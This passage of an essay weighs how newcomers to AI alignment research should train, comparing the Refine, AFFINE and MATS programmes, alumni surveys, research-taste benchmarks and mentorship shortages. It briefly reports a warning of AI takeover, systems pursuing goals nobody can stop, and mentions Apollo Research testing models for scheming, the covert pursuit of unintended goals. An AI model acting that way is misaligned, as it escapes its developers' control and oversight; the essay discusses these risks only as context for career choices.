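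These ratings are more useful for judging whether the month would be pleasant and sociable than for judging its effect on research. A big change to someone's model of alignment can be an improvement or a mistake, and a person who has just adopted the new model is badly placed to tell which. A rating of long-term productivity made after one month is a forecast. To measure the seminar's effect, the organisers would also need to follow similar people who did not attend. Refine is a reason to be careful with participants' ratings, because all of its participants said they would highly recommend it and Shimi still scored it 0 out of 5.

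### Is there time to train people?

After Refine, Shimi came to doubt the programme's aim as well as its execution. He wrote that training people to find new directions avoids the central difficulty of working out what would solve alignment, and leaves it to the next generation. That may be right if there is plenty of time, because the benefits compound, but he thought that with little time it made sense only for someone without a plan. Shimi's own plan was his team's research at Conjecture into why alignment is hard and how to make progress on it, so he went back to that.

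Some leading researchers now think there is very little time. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing goals and running things, with nobody able to stop them. A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down.

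If Christiano is right and newcomers need five years, many of them will be too late, though he described a risk rather than a certainty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a takeover happens before a newcomer who starts today can contribute a new agenda. That halves the expected value of training her to find one. If the training was worth ten times as much as adding her to an existing agenda, it is still worth five times as much. If it was worth only one and a half times as much, it is now worth three quarters as much, and she should join the existing agenda. These multiples have to allow for the chance that she never finds a new agenda, which is probably high.

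Short timelines count against a five-year doctorate under an excellent mentor as much as against five years of thinking alone. They most clearly favour work that produces useful results within months, and a beginner will usually get such results soonest on a project that a mentor has already thought through. Shimi was considering a different choice, whether an experienced researcher with a plan should train others or carry it out. Newcomers don't face that choice yet, because they are the ones who would be trained.

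### Will AI do the well-specified research first?

By Patel's summary, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find the solution while AI research is speeding up. AFFINE's organisers also expect developers to hand alignment research to AI by default, but they say people find it hard to evaluate intellectual work that they couldn't do themselves. They also say AI improves fastest where success is easy to check, as in coding and technical mathematics, so they expect progress to depend on people who can find the right questions.

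The argument relies on a distinction from *TastyBench*, a project on measuring research taste in language models, between strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) and tactical taste (choosing how to work on it). AI is already strong at tactical taste. The automated alignment researchers of August 2026 improved training methods for failures that people had already defined. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but the model is ahead even at the low end.

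There is some evidence that choosing questions is harder for AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. Here, by contrast, the models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This doesn't necessarily contradict AFFINE's organisers, who expect AI to get the broad direction wrong. A model scores well on this test by predicting where a field will go, and the organisers think the alignment field is mostly going to the wrong places.

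Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran the most direct test on alignment, in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, with strong confidence, had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers would agree with that researcher about which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the other models performed at about chance.

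With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Still, the models that scored near chance included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

The test's design may explain part of the gap. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the other 18 pairs, models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, and they did 17 points better when Baig and colleagues removed the question. The researchers could also discuss the proposals with a colleague, whereas the models judged alone. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers first had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, about as long as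 Alice has for Bob.

The human judgements were not very reliable either. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies to cases that Baig and colleagues had selected for being clear. So good judgement of research already seems to be scarce among people, and those who have it will become more valuable if AI takes over more of the other work. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects, like Chen and colleagues, that people will go on choosing what to measure.

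None of this shows that a newcomer can acquire that judgement at a seminar like AFFINE, or that she should try to acquire it without a mentor. The ten researchers had six months to four years of experience, and Baig and colleagues recruited them from an independent research centre and the mentoring programme MATS. AFFINE could test its teaching by asking participants, and similar applicants who were rejected, to judge the same proposals before and after the month-long seminar. It would have to write new proposals, because every proposal in TASTE is for the kind of empirical work that AFFINE tells its participants to avoid.

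## MATS: what became of newcomers who worked under mentors

MATS, where Wentworth taught in 2022, takes almost the opposite approach to AFFINE. Participants join an experienced researcher's agenda and must present a project at the end. The programme is also far larger than Refine or AFFINE, and in August 2026 it counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. Its name once stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

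### Joining a stream

Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who pass the early tests then apply to streams within a track. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, one or more mentors lead each stream, which follows a research agenda. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

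The next programme runs for 12 weeks from January 2027, in Berkeley and London. Participants receive $19,200 plus housing and travel. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, or about 12 hours in total, compared with the five minutes Alice has for Bob. Participants whose mentor endorses them can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply succeed. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) says that about 75% of all participants continue, and that it expects those who do to work highly autonomously by then.

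Mentors differ widely in how much freedom they give participants before that, according to the stream descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026*. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave participants "significant tactical freedom". In Anthropic's stream, mentors pitch projects, participants may pitch their own, and everyone has about a week to try some out before choosing. One biosecurity mentor offers "wide latitude", even for ideas the mentor has not considered, but has to agree to the final choice. MATS's overall outcome figures therefore combine people who carried out an assigned project with people who tested their own idea under supervision.

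MATS also limits which agendas newcomers can join. In one selection round, it asked advisers to rate prospective mentors, accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and added some with lower ratings to make the research more varied. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues write in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024) that they want a diverse set of research bets and consider whether an agenda could lead to a new paradigm. Even so, 52% of the presentations that winter featured interpretability, and the organisers planned to reduce its share. Wentworth worries that newcomers who choose for themselves mostly choose the same few ideas, but the work of mentored newcomers can be just as uniform if their mentors pursue similar research.

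### The 2024 survey of alumni

According to MATS's latest figure, 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) about their careers, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since joining MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

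When asked about MATS's role, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Those are quite different answers, since someone who chose "possibly" may still think the work would probably have happened anyway. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better.

Among respondents, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of peers. Mentors with little time or mentoring experience generally provided less value, which fits Shah's emphasis on continuing feedback. One alumnus said the best part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", and credited this mostly to mentorship but also to other contact with experienced people.

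MATS also asked whether it had done harm, and published seven critical answers. One person plausibly would have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine learning job, and another would have spent more time learning to code. A third complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a talk had taken time from research. One had slightly damaged relations with a doctoral supervisor by leaving for a while, and one wished they had waited a year and come with better skills. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change was good. The most critical respondent called the experience slightly negative overall because it had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community.

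Kulveit fears that a mentor's agenda will displace a newcomer's own question. None of the seven complained of this, but a survey would probably miss it, since people who have come to like their new question have no reason to report losing the old one.

### What the survey leaves open

About 85 alumni did not answer. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be about 36% if none of those 85 were, and about 90% if all of them were. People whose careers are going well are probably more willing to describe them, so 78% is more likely too high than too low.

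MATS had also chosen these people for their promise. Its staff wrote in 2024 that the necessary skills usually take years to develop, while the main research phase lasted ten weeks, so the program relied heavily on finding the right people. They preferred applicants who were already 90% of the way to having those skills. Many such people would have done well without MATS, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many.

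At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, Rocket and colleagues asked the 63 participants what they would otherwise have been doing. About 15 of them (24%) said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor elsewhere, and 21% said working at a technology company outside the field. So even a perfect measurement of what MATS adds would mostly be a comparison with alternatives other than starting an agenda alone.

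Only some of the benefits of MATS come from working on a mentor's agenda. Participants also received money, housing, contacts and a recognised line on their CV. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis from May 2026, gives some idea of how much these matter. Its section *Where do MATS alumni go?* covers a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. Among the benefits they credited to MATS, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analysis names no author or publisher. It is probably internal MATS work, because it uses application records and mentors' ratings that an outsider would be unlikely to have, but its figures deserve more caution than those MATS has published under its own name.

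Jobs and publications also don't show that the research helps. If Wentworth is right that most of the field works on easy problems that don't matter, its organisations would still hire MATS alumni to work on those problems.

An evaluation specialist who audited 17 training programmes, including MATS, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that the field funds them without knowing whether they work, although cheap retrospective studies are possible. One such study could follow applicants just above and just below the cut-off. According to *MATS fellow selection*, about 63 applicants for summer 2026 ended up on a waiting list. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so applicants just either side of the cut-off were probably much alike.

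That study would measure the effect of the whole program. To isolate the effect of working on someone else's idea, MATS could compare streams where mentors assign the project with streams where participants largely choose it. Both groups get the same money, housing and peers. The comparison would be rough because the streams differ in subject and in the kind of person they attract, but it would match the newcomer's choice more closely than anything MATS has published.

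### Do mentored newcomers start new directions?

Marius Hobbhahn, whose mentor at MATS was Evan Hubinger, now heads Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. When the 2024 survey asked about other results, he wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". In a statement on the MATS website, he explained that Apollo's founders had got to know and trust each other during the programme. So he credits the people he met there more than the experience of carrying out Hubinger's agenda, although he met them by joining it.

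Timaeus is closer to what Refine was looking for. Jesse Hoogland and others founded it to pursue developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In the answers MATS published, Hoogland said a similar agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. By the winter of 2023–24 he was a MATS mentor himself. Jessica Rumbelow was also a mentor by then. She had taken part in MATS in 2022, when she and Matthew Watkins found odd fragments of text that made GPT models malfunction.

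MATS says that 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active, and that alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives. A start-up can pursue an established agenda, so these figures don't measure how many new research directions alumni have started. Nobody seems to have judged MATS alumni by the standard Shimi used to give Refine 0 out of 5. The cases show that a newcomer can join an agenda and later leave it to start another, but not how often this happens or how many people would have started something sooner without a mentor.

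The 29% of respondents who were doing independent research are similarly hard to interpret, since some people work independently because they have not found a job. One alumnus had about ten project ideas to pursue alone, but another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and was grateful for the contacts made at MATS. In a review of people who had extended their stay after a 2024 programme, MATS found that 33% were doing independent research about five months later and 17% had no employment.

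Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, wants more people to found organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he argues that many existing agendas could absorb more people, and that if ideas are the bottleneck, the field should try many of them. One reader welcomed more good founders but did not want to urge juniors to become one. The reader wrote that founders constantly have to make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong.

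### What employers want

MATS's job figures partly reflect what employers want. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, reports on 31 anonymous interviews MATS held with researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. The paper divides researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, develop original ideas that link theory with experiments. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez, run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers manage people and projects.

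Most organisations wanted Iterators, and growing ones also wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted Connectors, unless an experienced one with a strong record asked to join. Small organisations usually form around one founder's vision and need people to carry it out. Even funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few promising existing directions to many new agendas. A co-author said in the comments that many interviewees had wanted something like fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors.

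Yams and colleagues checked a common claim, close to Shah's, that the field mainly lacks people who can lead research. They found it somewhat accurate, mostly for mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than research vision. But Iterators can move beyond being research contributors. Perez, for example, leads many projects, and Yams and colleagues concluded that MATS should favour Iterators partly because, with enough experience, they often do well in a Connector's role.

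A commenter pointed out that this evidence is weak, because asking organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Vacancies reflect how many people the existing agendas can use. They are a poor measure of the value of an agenda that nobody has started, because whoever starts it would probably have to found an organisation instead of applying to one.

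By late 2025 the answers had begun to change. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but most of those organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more everyday experimental work. Some interviewees also said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A newcomer who hopes to lead research may therefore finish a mentored project with a good paper but little evidence that they can choose the next project themselves.

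### More applicants than mentors

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that "alignment is mentorship-constrained". He told people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. According to the 2025 interviews, even organisations with money to hire lack senior people to supervise juniors. In the winter of 2023–24, 95% of MATS mentors said that supervising one more participant would have taken time from their own projects.

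That winter MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants. It set a high bar because it preferred mistakenly rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. According to the unsigned analysis, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, or between 5% and 6%. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*, a summary of MATS's own page, also gives 120 places. In autumn 2026, MATS began running three programmes a year instead of two, which creates more places but requires more of the mentors' time.

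Most people who want a mentor through MATS will not get one on any given attempt. In a comment written when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd said that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers with no better option, and that independent research would be worse for them. He has suggested that many rejected applicants should build their skills through a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job, though he admits that this can be deeply unsatisfying for people who think AGI is near.

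Ngo suggested looking for a mentor outside alignment, because most of the best researchers and mentors did not yet work on it. He added that because doctorates take so long, students should make sure their supervisor would be excited about a project relevant to alignment. He accepted that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and advised anyone keen to try it to choose research with fast feedback. An experiment that fails within a day can reveal some of the mistakes a mentor would have caught. The problems Benson-Tilsen most wants newcomers to work on offer very little fast feedback.
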